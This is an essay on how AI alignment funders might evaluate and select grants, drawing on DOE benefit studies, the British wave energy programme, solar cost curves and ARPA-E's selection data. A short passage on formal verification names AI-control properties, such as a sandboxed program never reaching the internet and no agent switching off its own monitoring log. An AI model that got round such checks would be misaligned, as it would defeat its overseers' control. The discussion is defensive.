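An alignment funder could use the committee's three types almost unchanged. A realised benefit would be a method that AI developers use, such as a monitoring scheme that stops a model from doing damage. An option benefit would be a method that works but developers don't yet want, perhaps because it makes a model slower or guards against a danger that today's models don't pose. The method would be ready if models became more dangerous or governments demanded stronger checks. Everything else would be a knowledge benefit, including a clear demonstration that an approach fails.

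Alignment funders would often find it hard to tell option benefits from knowledge benefits. Engineers can establish that a coal gasifier works by running one, even if nobody wants to buy it, but nobody can test a debate method that way until the models it is mainly for exist. By the committee's rules, a technology still in development gives only knowledge benefits, however useful it may become, and most current alignment research would fall into that category. A funder who counted only realised benefits would therefore see little return on most grants, and would repeat the mistake the committee found in DOE's evaluations, which gave other kinds of benefit almost no weight.

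The purposes would need to change as well. Alignment research mainly aims to prevent serious failures, so its benefits are closest to the committee's security benefits, which the committee could value only within a very wide range. Energy savings can be measured by comparing electricity bills from one year to the next, but there is no similar record for a prevented disaster, so it would be a mistake to look for an alignment equivalent of the $30 billion.

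The record suggests some cheap habits that funders could adopt now:

- Write down, with each grant, a probability that it will reach a stated result by a stated date. Even the fast grants of 2026 leave time for this.
- Choose the grants to review at random, and add the largest ones. Otherwise the review will drift towards the best-known papers and the worst embarrassments.
- Follow up some of the rejected applicants. The Alignment Project, for example, has hundreds of refusals to sample from. Some of those applicants will have found money elsewhere, and their results would be some of the best available evidence on whether the refusals were mistakes.
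- Get people from outside to do the scoring. This is awkward in a small field where many of the experts receive money from the same few funders, so some reviewers may have to come from neighbouring fields.

Funders would also have to divide the credit among themselves. If every backer of the Alignment Project counted the whole benefit of a successful grant, the total would be several times too high. The committee's assumption of a five-year head start would be far too generous for much of this work. Researchers inside the AI companies might have found the same method a few months later, in which case the grant only let people use it those few months earlier. The value of this depends on what developers would have released in the meantime.

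## Rejecting an idea because it costs too much

Funders turn down many ideas that would probably work, because they expect the result to cost more than anyone will pay. In energy research the decision usually rests on a cost test with four steps:

1. Estimate what the technology will cost once engineers have finished developing it.
2. Put a range around the estimate to show how uncertain it is.
3. Set a cost target, the price the technology must reach to keep its funding.
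4. Compare the range with the target, and decide.

Every step in estimating an idea's cost involves a guess about something that does not exist yet. The British wave energy programme, which ran from 1974 to 1983 and cost about £15 million, shows how much can depend on those guesses. Its officials, engineers and critics all left detailed accounts.

### Pricing a power station that nobody had built

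Several teams designed rival machines for turning waves into electricity. Stephen Salter's team at Edinburgh University worked on the Duck, a row of floats that rocked on a long spine as waves passed. The National Engineering Laboratory developed an oscillating water column, a chamber where the rise and fall of the sea pushes air through a turbine. Others tried hinged rafts and air-filled bags.

To compare the machines, the programme's managers asked each team to design a 2 GW power station off South Uist in the Outer Hebrides. The consulting engineers Rendel, Palmer & Tritton then assessed the designs. According to Davies and colleagues, such a station would stretch about 100 km and contain several hundred machines. It would deliver about 3.7 TWh a year, roughly a fifth of what it would produce if it always ran at full power.

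In *Wave Energy in the United Kingdom*, Grove-Palmer, who managed the programme until 1982, sets out the simple arithmetic behind the early estimates. He took the yearly cost of owning a station as 10% of the cost of building it (7% for the capital and 3% for maintenance) and divided that by the yearly output. A station of Ducks built to the 1978 design would have cost £11.2 billion and produced 2.9 TWh a year. That is £1.12 billion a year for 2.9 billion kWh, or 39p per kWh. The 1979 design would have cost £4.2 billion and produced 4.1 TWh a year, which comes to 10p per kWh. British power stations then generated electricity at an average cost of about 2p per kWh.

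The estimates for the Duck moved a great deal over twenty years:

| Design | Estimate (pence per kWh) | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 2.6 | Consultants' early costing, converted by Grove-Palmer |
| 1978 | 39 | Consultants |
| 1979 | 10 | Revised reference design |
| 1981 | 4.5–5.6 | Research team |
| 1983 | 57 | Official review of 1999 |
| 1991 | 17 | Official review of 1999 |
| 1998 | 5.4 | Official review of 1999 |

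The estimated cost jumped between 1977 and 1978 for three reasons. The teams had first used wave records from a weather station 250 miles out in the Atlantic, where the waves carried 80–90 kW per metre, but buoys near South Uist measured about 48 kW. Engineers also cut the average output they assumed for a station from 65% of its full output to 25–30%. And estimated building costs rose two- to fourfold. At a conference near Heathrow in November 1978, officials put the cost of most designs at 20–50p.

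The teams then brought the estimates down by redesigning the machines. Salter's group, for example, replaced the Duck's original power machinery with gyroscopes in a sealed pod. The engineering was good, but the teams did nearly all of it on paper and in wave tanks. The largest models the programme tested in open water were one-tenth of full size.

### A target that halved

After the Heathrow conference the programme aimed for 10p per kWh. In March 1981 Grove-Palmer reported to ACORD, the council that advised the energy secretary, and asked what figure it would find encouraging. ACORD said 5p. He had to return with a final recommendation by March 1982, three or four months earlier than he had expected.

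The council had already asked Grove-Palmer in 1980 to drop most of the designs, and had refused to pay for developing the Duck's power machinery because it thought the prospects too poor. The Duck team carried on with much less money. So by the time the Duck had one of the lowest cost estimates, it was no longer one of the main candidates. Hansard (1990) records that the Duck received £1.8 million in all, including work after the main programme ended, while the programme cost about £15.5 million.

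Annual budgets made the test harsher. Salter complained that contracts for the year's work could arrive as late as mid-October, while the consultants needed everything by the end of October to report in time for the spring meeting. Wilson quotes him calling the result a "flash photograph" of whatever stage each design had reached.

When the council met on 19 March 1982, it had a cost range of 4–12p and an estimate that waves could supply about 20 TWh a year. The range was a large improvement on 1978, but the council concluded that wave power could not compete with other sources before 2025. A full-size demonstration in the open sea would cost an estimated £10 million. The department was cutting its annual renewables budget from over £17 million to about £11 million, so the council thought a demonstration would force the department to abandon more promising work. The council recommended no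 new development of wave power, and the demonstration never took place.

If every cost in the 4–12p range was equally likely, wave power had a three-in-four chance of beating the old 10p target but only a one-in-eight chance of beating 5p. The House of Commons energy committee later reported that ETSU, the government's assessors, had advised that even 5p was too high and that the system needed less than 4p. On the same assumption, wave power had no chance of meeting that standard, although the engineering had not changed.

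### The case against the decision

In its 1984 report, which Elliott quotes at length, the energy committee objected that the department had applied a cost target when nobody could know whether wave power would meet it. Everyone involved had understood from the start that they would learn little of value without sea trials on a reasonable scale. The committee also thought the target contradicted the purpose of the research, which was to insure against energy becoming much more expensive. It found no evidence that the department had ever applied a similar standard to fast breeder reactors or nuclear fusion, which cost far more, so early in their development.

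Salter made the same complaint, comparing the exercise to deciding aviation policy on the data available in 1910. He also disputed the consultants' inputs. His team had quotes of £208 a tonne for the Duck's steel canister and concrete casing, while the consultants used £10,000 a tonne, a difference of £2.7 million per Duck. The consultants also assumed that a valve would fail 68 times as often in a wave machine as in a wind turbine. These figures come from David Ross, a journalist who campaigned for wave power and whose accounts Wilson considers one-sided. They are better evidence of how far apart the two sides were than of which side was right.

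Grove-Palmer thought that stopping was "a criminal waste". By his account, several teams had estimates close to 5p, and five of them believed they could go lower. He wanted another 9–12 months to settle the details of a prototype, then £10–20 million to build one of 2–4 MW. The department's chief scientist had excluded the programme managers from the 1982 meeting, so Grove-Palmer could not make this case there. He was not neutral, and admitted that he might have been too close to the work to judge it fairly.

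### The official defence

Davies and colleagues gave the department's best answer three years later. By then the consultants had given every part of the cost a tolerance and combined the tolerances into a probability distribution for each design. Most designs came out at 8–14p in 1982 money, with only a low probability of getting below 8p. The energy minister David Hunt told Parliament much the same about all large-scale designs, including the Duck, with a threshold of 9p in 1984 money (Hansard, 1985).

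Officials had also compared wave power's costs with the value of its electricity in nine scenarios, including some with expensive fuel. The benefits never covered the costs, though they reached 90% of them in the most favourable scenario, at the lowest cost of 8p. This partly answers the committee's point about insurance. In many instances the consultants were more optimistic than the teams and estimated lower costs.

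But the 1985 figures have two weaknesses. Davies and colleagues called the energy output the most uncertain part of the calculation, because nobody had tested most designs at more than one-fiftieth scale. The range of 8–14p also leaves out the Duck, the design that the assessors thought might meet the target. The consultants could not estimate its cost, because they expected it to be out of action too often. ETSU then assumed that engineers would solve this problem and estimated that the cost "might possibly be 5p", but told readers to treat this figure with great caution.

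Thorpe's *A Brief Review of Wave Energy* (1999) contains evidence for both sides. He reported that the government's 1992 review and his own both found the early hopes for the original machines "unfounded". He costed the 1983 Duck at 57p, probably in late-1990s money. British prices had about doubled since 1982, but even half of 57p is more than five times the 5p target. The 1998 Duck, however, came out at 5.4p, or about 2.7p in 1982 money, which is well below the target.

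The 5.4p estimate deserves little weight. Thorpe had a month for the review, relied mostly on the design teams' data, and warned that the estimates would stay uncertain until somebody ran full-size machines. He also described a cycle in such estimates. An idea looks cheap at first, research uncovers problems and the estimate rises, a redesign lowers it, and then researchers find problems with the new design. Wave power went through this cycle at least twice. A low estimate that follows a recent redesign is therefore probably too low, and the team's 1981 estimate of 4.5–5.6p was one of these.

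### What a sea trial was worth

A £10 million trial could still have been a good bet, even if wave power would probably fail. There was a one-in-eight chance that a machine would beat 5p per kWh. If one did, its cost would on average be 4.5p, halfway between 4p and 5p. Each kWh would then cost 0.5p less than electricity at 5p, so generating 20 TWh a year would save £100 million annually.

If the stations start operating after 15 years and run for 25, those savings are worth about £336 million at the time of the trial, at the 8% discount rate Wilson gives for the public sector. On these assumptions, the government should have been willing to pay up to one-eighth of that, £42 million, for a trial that would settle the question.

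The assumptions are generous, and changing any one of them lowers the figure:

| Assumptions | Most that a trial could cost and still be worth it |
|---|---|
| As above | £42 million |
| A successful trial leads to another £200 million of development | £17 million |
| A commercial discount rate of 15% | £10 million |
| A chance of one in fifty instead of one in eight | £7 million |

At 8% and with no further development costs, the trial breaks even if the chance of success is about 3%. The council's range suggests a higher chance. The 1985 distributions suggest the chance was small for most designs, but they aren't a reliable guide to the Duck's chance.

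The 4–12p range also mixes uncertainty about each machine with differences between machines. A funder can build the cheapest machine and ignore the rest, so what matters is the chance that at least one beats the target. If three designs each had an independent one-in-eight chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about one in three. The real figure would be lower, because all the designs relied on the same wave data and needed similar cables and repair ships, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

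Still, a wave trial had to be a better use of the money than the next best option, which in 1982 was wind. Wilson cites official estimates from the late 1970s of £320–380 per kW of capacity for wind and £4,000–9,000 for wave. With about £11 million a year for all renewables, the council could reasonably choose wind even if it thought a wave trial was worth more than £10 million. That is a much better argument for rejecting the trial than the claim that wave power had failed a cost test.

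### Later attempts at wave power

In 1985 critics in Parliament pointed to a 500 kW wave plant on the Norwegian shore with an estimated cost of 3.4p. ETSU's estimate for large British stations in deep water was 9–15p. A storm wrecked the Norwegian plant in 1988. Building a machine to survive storms is so expensive because, according to Thorpe's data, one that earns its revenue from average waves of about 20 kW per metre must also withstand seas of over 1,000 kW per metre.

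Thorpe expected about 3 MW of full-size machines around Britain within a few years of 1999. A 500 kW oscillating water column started up on the island of Islay in 2000, and the Edinburgh firm Pelamis connected a floating machine to the grid in 2004. Pelamis went into administration in 2014, and Aquamarine Power, another leading Scottish developer, did the same in 2015.

The Scottish government set up Wave Energy Scotland in late 2014 to keep the work going. It pays the full cost of development, so small firms do not need private investors at the riskiest stage, and projects compete for funding at each stage. Two teams it funded tested scaled-down machines off Orkney in 2021 and 2022. British wave power is still at the testing stage in 2026.

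The later record suggests that the officials were closer to the truth about cost than the design teams were. We still don't know what the Duck would have cost, because nobody has built one at full size.

### Solar panels and the experience curve

Solar panels were also far too expensive in 1985, when the council called them a "long shot", but they are now one of the cheapest ways to make electricity.

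The unit cost of solar panels fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled, a pattern called an experience curve. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, it drops to 11% of its starting level after ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in output, and to about 1% after twenty.

According to Roser (2020), in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?*, the price of solar modules fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, after inflation, an average fall of about 20% for each doubling of cumulative capacity. Cumulative capacity grew from about 0.3 MW to nearly 580,000 MW over the same period, or about 21 doublings. A steady 20% fall per doubling would have brought the price down to only about $1.

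Most forecasters underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the fall between 2010 and 2020, from the large models that researchers use to study climate policy. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall cuts the cost by about a quarter, while a 15% annual fall cuts it by four-fifths.

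Experts did not do much better when researchers asked them directly. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert elicitations, which are structured interviews that get probability estimates from specialists, with simple statistical forecasts for six energy technologies. Some of the statistical forecasts used the experience curve, and others extended the past trend over time. Actual 2019 costs fell inside the statistical ranges more often than inside the experts' ranges. Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

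For a technology with a production record, a funder should probably trust the cost curve over a panel of experts, and expect even the curve to overestimate future costs slightly. But a study of this kind can only include technologies that firms went on to make and sell, so it provides little evidence about an idea at the stage wave power had reached in 1982.

### When the curve does not help

An experience curve shows how cost falls as more units are built. The Duck's estimated cost fell from 39p to 10p in a year without anyone building a full-size Duck, so the fall is not evidence of how production would have changed the cost.

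The technology also needs room for its installed capacity to double many times. Suppose the first 2 GW wave station had produced electricity at 8p, and the cost had then fallen by 20% with each doubling. Reaching the 5p target would take about 2.1 doublings, or a little over four stations. Those stations would produce about 16 TWh a year, four-fifths of the 20 TWh that the council thought British waves could supply. Exports might have provided more room. The savings from mass-producing the machines within a single station can't be added, because the consultants had already included them. Solar modules, by contrast, are small and identical, and buyers with special needs, such as satellite operators, paid high prices for the early ones.

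Some technologies don't get cheaper as output grows. American nuclear plants became more expensive as utilities built more of them, partly because safety rules and designs kept changing. Where costs do fall as output grows, the lower costs may also be causing some of the growth, since people buy more of something when other advances make it cheaper. A government that pays for an extra doubling of output may therefore get a smaller cost reduction than the learning curve predicts.

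### What takes the place of price in alignment research

Nobody sells alignment by the kilowatt-hour, but somebody still has to pay for each method. The cost comes mainly in three forms:

- Skilled labour, such as the years that researchers spend working out by hand what part of a model does.
- Compute, the processing needed to train or run AI. A debate between two AI systems needs at least twice as much as a single answer.
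- Lost performance, when a safer model is slower, refuses useful work or gives worse answers.

Labour is a one-off cost, like building a power station, provided the method carries over to the next model. Compute and lost performance are more like fuel, because developers incur them every time someone uses the model, and companies that compete on price and quality probably mind them more. A funder could set a target for these recurring costs, for example that a monitoring method should add no more than 10% to the cost of running a model. The 10% would be as much a judgement as the 5p was. It would help to agree the target with the developers who would have to use the method, and to avoid tightening it sharply in the year before the decision.

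The funder should also ask which input makes up most of the cost, and whether anyone else is likely to make it cheaper. For wave power, the main cost was large structures at sea. The steel, concrete and repair ships came from mature industries, so no outside development was likely to cut their cost tenfold. For much alignment research, the main cost is expert labour, which AI companies are spending enormous sums to make cheaper. A cost estimate based on today's researchers working at today's speed could be out of date within a year or two.

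### Formal verification

Formal verification is the clearest example so far. It means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do, called a specification, in a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof covers every case the specification describes, not only the cases somebody tested. This makes it attractive for AI safety, but for decades it took so much labour that it was impractical for almost everything.

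The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including building tools. At that rate, verifying a million lines of code would take more than 2,000 person-years. A funder who rejected verification for large systems because of those numbers applied the cost test correctly.

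AI can now produce very long machine-checked proofs. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof, released on 20 November 2026, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which makes it about 85 times as long as the seL4 proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed within five days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed both. Line counts are a poor measure of effort, and proving a theorem about numbers is a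 different task from proving something about a messy program. Even so, labour estimates from 2009, or even from 2024, are now out of date.

The strongest reply is that labour was never the only obstacle. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so they know what a proof must establish. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to behave safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which advocates this approach, lists three parts it needs: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces the proof. Reducing the labour of proof mainly helps with the third. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, or the world model is wrong, the system can still cause harm despite a flawless proof.

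AI can also draft specifications, but a person still has to check that the draft matches what people want. This is much harder than checking a proof, because a computer can verify a proof but not whether a page of formulas captures "do not manipulate the user".

The reply is much weaker against narrower uses. Engineers can already specify precisely what some of the software around a model must do. For instance, a program in a sealed test environment must never reach the internet, and no agent may switch off its own monitoring log. These requirements are close to the properties that the seL4 team proved, and they matter for AI control. Labour was a large part of the obstacle to these uses, so a funder who rejected them because of cost should recalculate with current prices.

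## Choosing between proposals when experts disagree

A cost test removes some ideas, but funders usually still have more plausible proposals than they can fund. The standard way to choose among them is peer review, in which outside specialists score each proposal and the funder funds them in order of average score until the budget runs out. The alternative is to ask the same specialists for reviews but let one person who knows the field decide.

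The choice of method matters most when reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers each score two proposals on a scale that goes up to five. The first proposal gets 3, 3.5 and 4, and the second gets 2, 3.5 and 5. Both average 3.5, so they tie when ranked by average score. But one reviewer thinks the second is excellent, and somebody who reads the reviews can find out why.

Earlier research partly supports both following reviewers' scores and letting someone overrule them. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 National Academies assessment, cites three examples. Boudreau and colleagues found in a randomised experiment that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which is a reason to let someone overrule them. But Li and Agha found that medical research grants with clearly worse scores led to about 15% fewer citations, even after allowing for the researchers' past records.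 Hoffman and colleagues found that people whom managers hired despite lower scores on a hiring test left sooner.

### How ARPA-E chooses

The best evidence from energy research comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which Congress created in 2007 and first funded in 2009. It is modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, and backs risky energy technologies that industry is unlikely to develop alone. The National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E* sets out the process:

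1. A programme director picks a technical problem and sets targets. One early programme wanted electric car batteries at $250 per kWh or less, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800–1,200.
2. Applicants send a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside experts score it, and ARPA-E encourages some applicants to write a full proposal.
3. Experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The first three usually count for 30% each and the plan for 10%. The experts also write comments.
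4. Applicants read the reviews and can reply, typically in four pages or fewer.
5. A board, which the programme director usually chairs, recommends projects to the head of the agency, who makes the final decision.

The scores are not binding, and the head of the agency nearly always follows the programme director's recommendation. Directors are scientists and engineers on three-year terms, so they do not need to make safe choices to protect a long career at the agency. They can also aim for a mix of technical approaches and change a project's milestones once it is under way. If a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handles it.

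### Comparing ARPA-E's choices with a ranking

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, so researchers can compare its choices with those a ranking by score would have produced. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) makes this comparison for 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, excluding ARPA-E's open calls, which cover all energy technologies at once. Each proposal had three reviews on average, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

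For each programme, the researchers counted the proposals that ARPA-E had chosen, ranked all the proposals by average score, and drew a line below that number of proposals. In the battery programme, for example, ARPA-E chose 9 of 74 proposals, so the line came after the ninth-highest score. ARPA-E would have rejected any chosen project below the line if it had selected by average score alone. The researchers then repeated the exercise using each proposal's lowest score, which favours proposals that no reviewer disliked, and its highest score, which favours proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly.

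The study covered the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, on which ARPA-E had spent $393 million. If directors had funded proposals strictly in order of average score, 55% of these projects would have fallen below the cutoff. The share was 52% when proposals were ranked by lowest score and 47% by highest score, and 28% fell below the cutoff in all three rankings. If directors had ignored the scores entirely, about 69% would have fallen below the cutoff, so directors did use the scores, but loosely. Each extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

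Among proposals with the same average, directors were more likely to choose those that split the reviewers. Each extra point of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, added about 14 percentage points to a proposal's chance of being chosen. In the example above, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second proposal would have had about a 14-point advantage. Most real differences in spread were smaller, and a typical one added about 6 points. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews.

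The evidence on enthusiastic reviewers is firmer. When the highest and lowest scores were analysed together, an extra point on a proposal's highest score raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on its lowest score made almost no difference.

Directors also tended to pick proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. But the researchers tested fifteen words, and this was the only one that clearly mattered after they allowed for the score, so the result may be due to chance.

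### How the low-scored projects performed

Goldstein and Kearney then checked whether the projects below the line had produced less. They counted publications, patent applications and "market engagement", which includes raising private money, forming a company and selling a product. The table compares projects whose average score fell below the line with the other funded projects, adjusting for programme, type of organisation and size of award. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

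| Output | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for low-scored projects (percentage points) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4 | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −2 | −17 to +13 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Projects whose lowest score was low did worse on two measures and were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. But the researchers made fifteen such comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

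The data are consistent with low-scored projects being anywhere from 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application. Overruling the reviewers did no visible harm in the first few years.

It is harder to tell whether the directors' discretion did any good. We cannot observe how the high-scoring proposals they passed over would have performed, because ARPA-E did not fund them. We would also expect equal results if neither reviewers nor directors could predict which projects would succeed. And the study covers only full proposals, submitted after ARPA-E had turned away about four in five concept papers. If reviewers are biased against novel ideas, much of the damage may happen at that earlier stage.

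The outputs are also short-term. Even the oldest projects had started only six years before the study ended, and a programme like this may depend on one or two enormous successes that take decades. The National Academies thought the low-scored projects might eventually match the others on average but have more big winners and more complete failures.

The results also depend on who the directors were. ARPA-E recruits them mainly by word of mouth, all have research doctorates, and they usually get the job by pitching the programme they will run. They also varied widely in how much they used their discretion. By a slightly different measure, the share of projects that a ranking would have rejected ranged from about 30% in some programmes to 91% in others. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) lists discretion as one of four features of the ARPA model, along with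 organisational flexibility, programmes that staff design themselves, and active management of projects. A funder who copied only the discretion might get different results.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the same small group. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the National Academies' review, and Kearney now invests through a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. This is no reason to dismiss their work, but the National Academies' figures do not independently confirm it.

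### What happened to the companies

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, by Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with other American clean-technology startups, in a dataset of 1,287 firms. Over the next four years, the ARPA-E startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times.

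The ARPA-E companies did not clearly do better as businesses than similar firms. The researchers found no significant difference in how much venture capital they had raised by 2017, whether they survived to 2019, or whether they reached a sale or stock-market listing. The sample is too small to settle this, and the ARPA-E companies might have raised anything from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar firms.

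The companies ARPA-E funded did much better than those it rejected, even though the comparison used only rejected applicants that the agency had publicly encouraged. The rejected firms raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of similar companies. But the funded companies were stronger from the start. Before the awards, 56% of them had raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected firms. The researchers adjusted for this, but could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from ARPA-E's help and how much from its skill in choosing. The gap also doesn't show that directors choose better than a ranking would, because nobody knows how the companies picked by a ranking would have done.

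### How alignment funders choose

The Alignment Project combines scoring with judgement. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. Assessors judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and the team's ability to deliver. The timetable allowed one week for this assessment.

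UK AISI received 800 or more applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. More than nine in ten rejections therefore came at the first stage, based on a form of about 1,200 words. Applicants were much less likely to pass that stage than to go from the shortlist to a grant, so a funder worried about losing unusual ideas should start by examining the first stage.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor from AISI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board, independent of the sponsors, assessed the revised proposals. This is nearly the opposite of ARPA-E's arrangement, in which the person who shapes the programme also picks the projects. Independent assessment stops sponsors from favouring proposals they helped to write, but it gives less say to the people who know a proposal best. Each organisation paying into the fund could also score proposals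 by its own criteria, so a proposal that divided the panel might still have found a funder.

Philanthropic funders give individuals more power. Coefficient Giving has run an open call for AI safety research that lists the research areas it wants to support, with eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each. Applicants first submit an expression of interest. A typical grant needs little approval beyond that of the grantmaker who investigates it, so the grantmaker's role is much like that of an ARPA-E programme director.

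At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller fund, one fund manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5, according to *Our grantmaking process*. Other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

Under this rule one opponent can block a grant. If three managers each give +3, the average is 3 and the grant passes. If two give +5 and the third gives −3, the average is 2.3 and it fails. ARPA-E's directors tended to favour divisive proposals like the second. The managers also read the first assessment before they score, which probably pulls their scores towards it and hides some of the disagreement.

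### Written scoring rubrics

In 2025, some applicants rejected by the large AI safety funders complained that these funders do not use a written rubric that lists criteria and assigns points to each. Without one, they argued, grantmakers can favour familiar people and topics without noticing, and applicants have to guess what the funder wants. Funders are unlikely to learn from such mistakes, because prevented disasters leave no record. The complaints were mostly about grants for AI policy and advocacy. They apply less to technical research, where Coefficient Giving at least states what it is looking for in its open call.

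Grantmakers reply that applicants would chase points under a scoring system. For example, an advocacy group that earned points for meeting officials could hold dozens of useless meetings. Grantmakers also say that the value of this work is too uncertain for numerical estimates to mean much. Some funds deliberately employ grantmakers with different principles. Several funders publish criteria but weigh them by overall judgement.

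ARPA-E avoids most of this dispute because its rubric is not binding. It publishes weights for its criteria and collects scores, but directors can depart from the scores and do so about half the time. Their record is a reason not to make a rubric binding, but nobody could have checked the effect of their discretion if ARPA-E had not collected the scores. An alignment funder could do the same and ask grantmakers to explain each departure in a sentence or two. This would help least with very large, unusual grants, such as the one to Resolution, because there are few similar proposals to rank them against.

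### What funders could record now

A funder that wants to test its choices later needs to be able to reconstruct the grants it would have made under a different method. It could keep:

- Every reviewer's score and comments from before any discussion, not just the average.
- A code for each reviewer that stays the same from round to round. Goldstein and Kearney could not tell whether directors trusted some reviewers more than others, partly because half the reviewers had written six reviews or fewer.
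- The list of proposals that a ranking would have funded, fixed on the day of the decision.
- The grantmaker's reason for each departure from that list, in both directions.
- The scores and reasons for applications that failed at the first stage, or for a random sample of them if there are too many.

These records would still not show how the rejected proposals would have done. To find out, a funder could spend a tenth of its budget on a random selection of proposals that scored well but that the grantmaker would have refused. In a fund the size of the Alignment Project, this would pay for about six average grants. The money would not be wasted, since reviewers liked these proposals. Outside assessors could later compare their results with those of the grantmaker's choices, without knowing which were which.

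One funder's results would probably not be enough to show whether a ranking picks more successful projects. Suppose 60 grants are split evenly between projects that a ranking would have chosen and projects it would have rejected, and about half of all the grants succeed. The margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 25 percentage points. With 600 grants it would be about 8 points, so funders would learn much more if they agreed on a common form and pooled their records.

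## Spreading money across approaches

A funder can choose every proposal well and still end up with a bad set of grants, because many of the grants may fail for the same reason. So the funder also has to decide how many approaches to fund and how much to give each one.

### Why a few large successes favour spreading

The National Research Council found that a handful of projects produced most of the benefit in each of the two American energy research programmes it reviewed. It said that industrial research follows the same pattern.

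In the efficiency programme, three of the 17 cases accounted for nearly all the savings. A funder who had backed four of the 17 at random would have missed all three 42% of the time, while one who had backed eight would have missed all three only 12% of the time. The average saving per project is the same for both funders, but the second is much less likely to save almost nothing. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real funders can choose better than at random and the committee chose some of the cases because they had succeeded.

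Spreading can also raise the average return, if the first few million dollars spent on an approach achieve more than the next few million.

The committee called diversification "essential" for DOE and wanted it to vary four things:

- the technologies it backed for each goal
- the organisations that did the research
- the time before a technology would be ready to use
- the future conditions in which a technology would be useful

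Funders can easily overlook that different approaches may depend on the same assumption. In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy paid for work on making liquid fuel from coal and on extracting oil from shale. The two technologies posed different engineering problems, but neither made commercial sense unless oil stayed expensive. When the oil price fell in the 1980s, both lost most of their purpose at once. The fossil energy programmes begun in the late 1970s cost $6.0 billion and produced $3.4 billion in realised economic benefits, while the more varied programmes that followed cost $4.5 billion and produced $7.4 billion. The early programmes also did worse because they had gone straight from small laboratory equipment to very large plants.

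The committee expected a varied portfolio to contain failures, and thought that a programme without any was too conservative.

### Counting assumptions instead of projects

Suppose ten projects each have a 10% chance of success, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

Now suppose that all ten projects rest on one assumption, which has an even chance of being true. Each project has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false. Each still has a 10% chance overall, so a funder who reads the proposals one at a time will see no difference. But the chance of at least one success is now only 45%, because the projects share an assumption and can all fail together. This is called correlated failure.

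If the funder instead backs two groups of five, and each group rests on its own assumption, the figure is 56%.

Adding projects that rest on the same assumption helps very little. Going from ten projects to twenty raises the chance of at least one success from 45% to 49%, and adding more can never raise it above 50%. A project that rests on a separate assumption, with the same 10% chance of success, helps more. Adding one such project to the original ten raises the chance to 50%, slightly more than adding ten on the shared assumption. Even if the separate project had only a 2% chance, it would add as much as an eleventh project on the shared assumption.

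A shared assumption does much less harm if it is probably true. In the table, each project's overall chance of success stays at 10%, and only the likelihood of the assumption changes.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that at least one of ten projects succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% |

So a funder should worry most about assumptions that are both widely shared and doubtful.

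All this supposes that one success is enough. Some technologies are more useful together, as when large batteries store the output of solar panels for the night. If the funder needs two successes, the order reverses:

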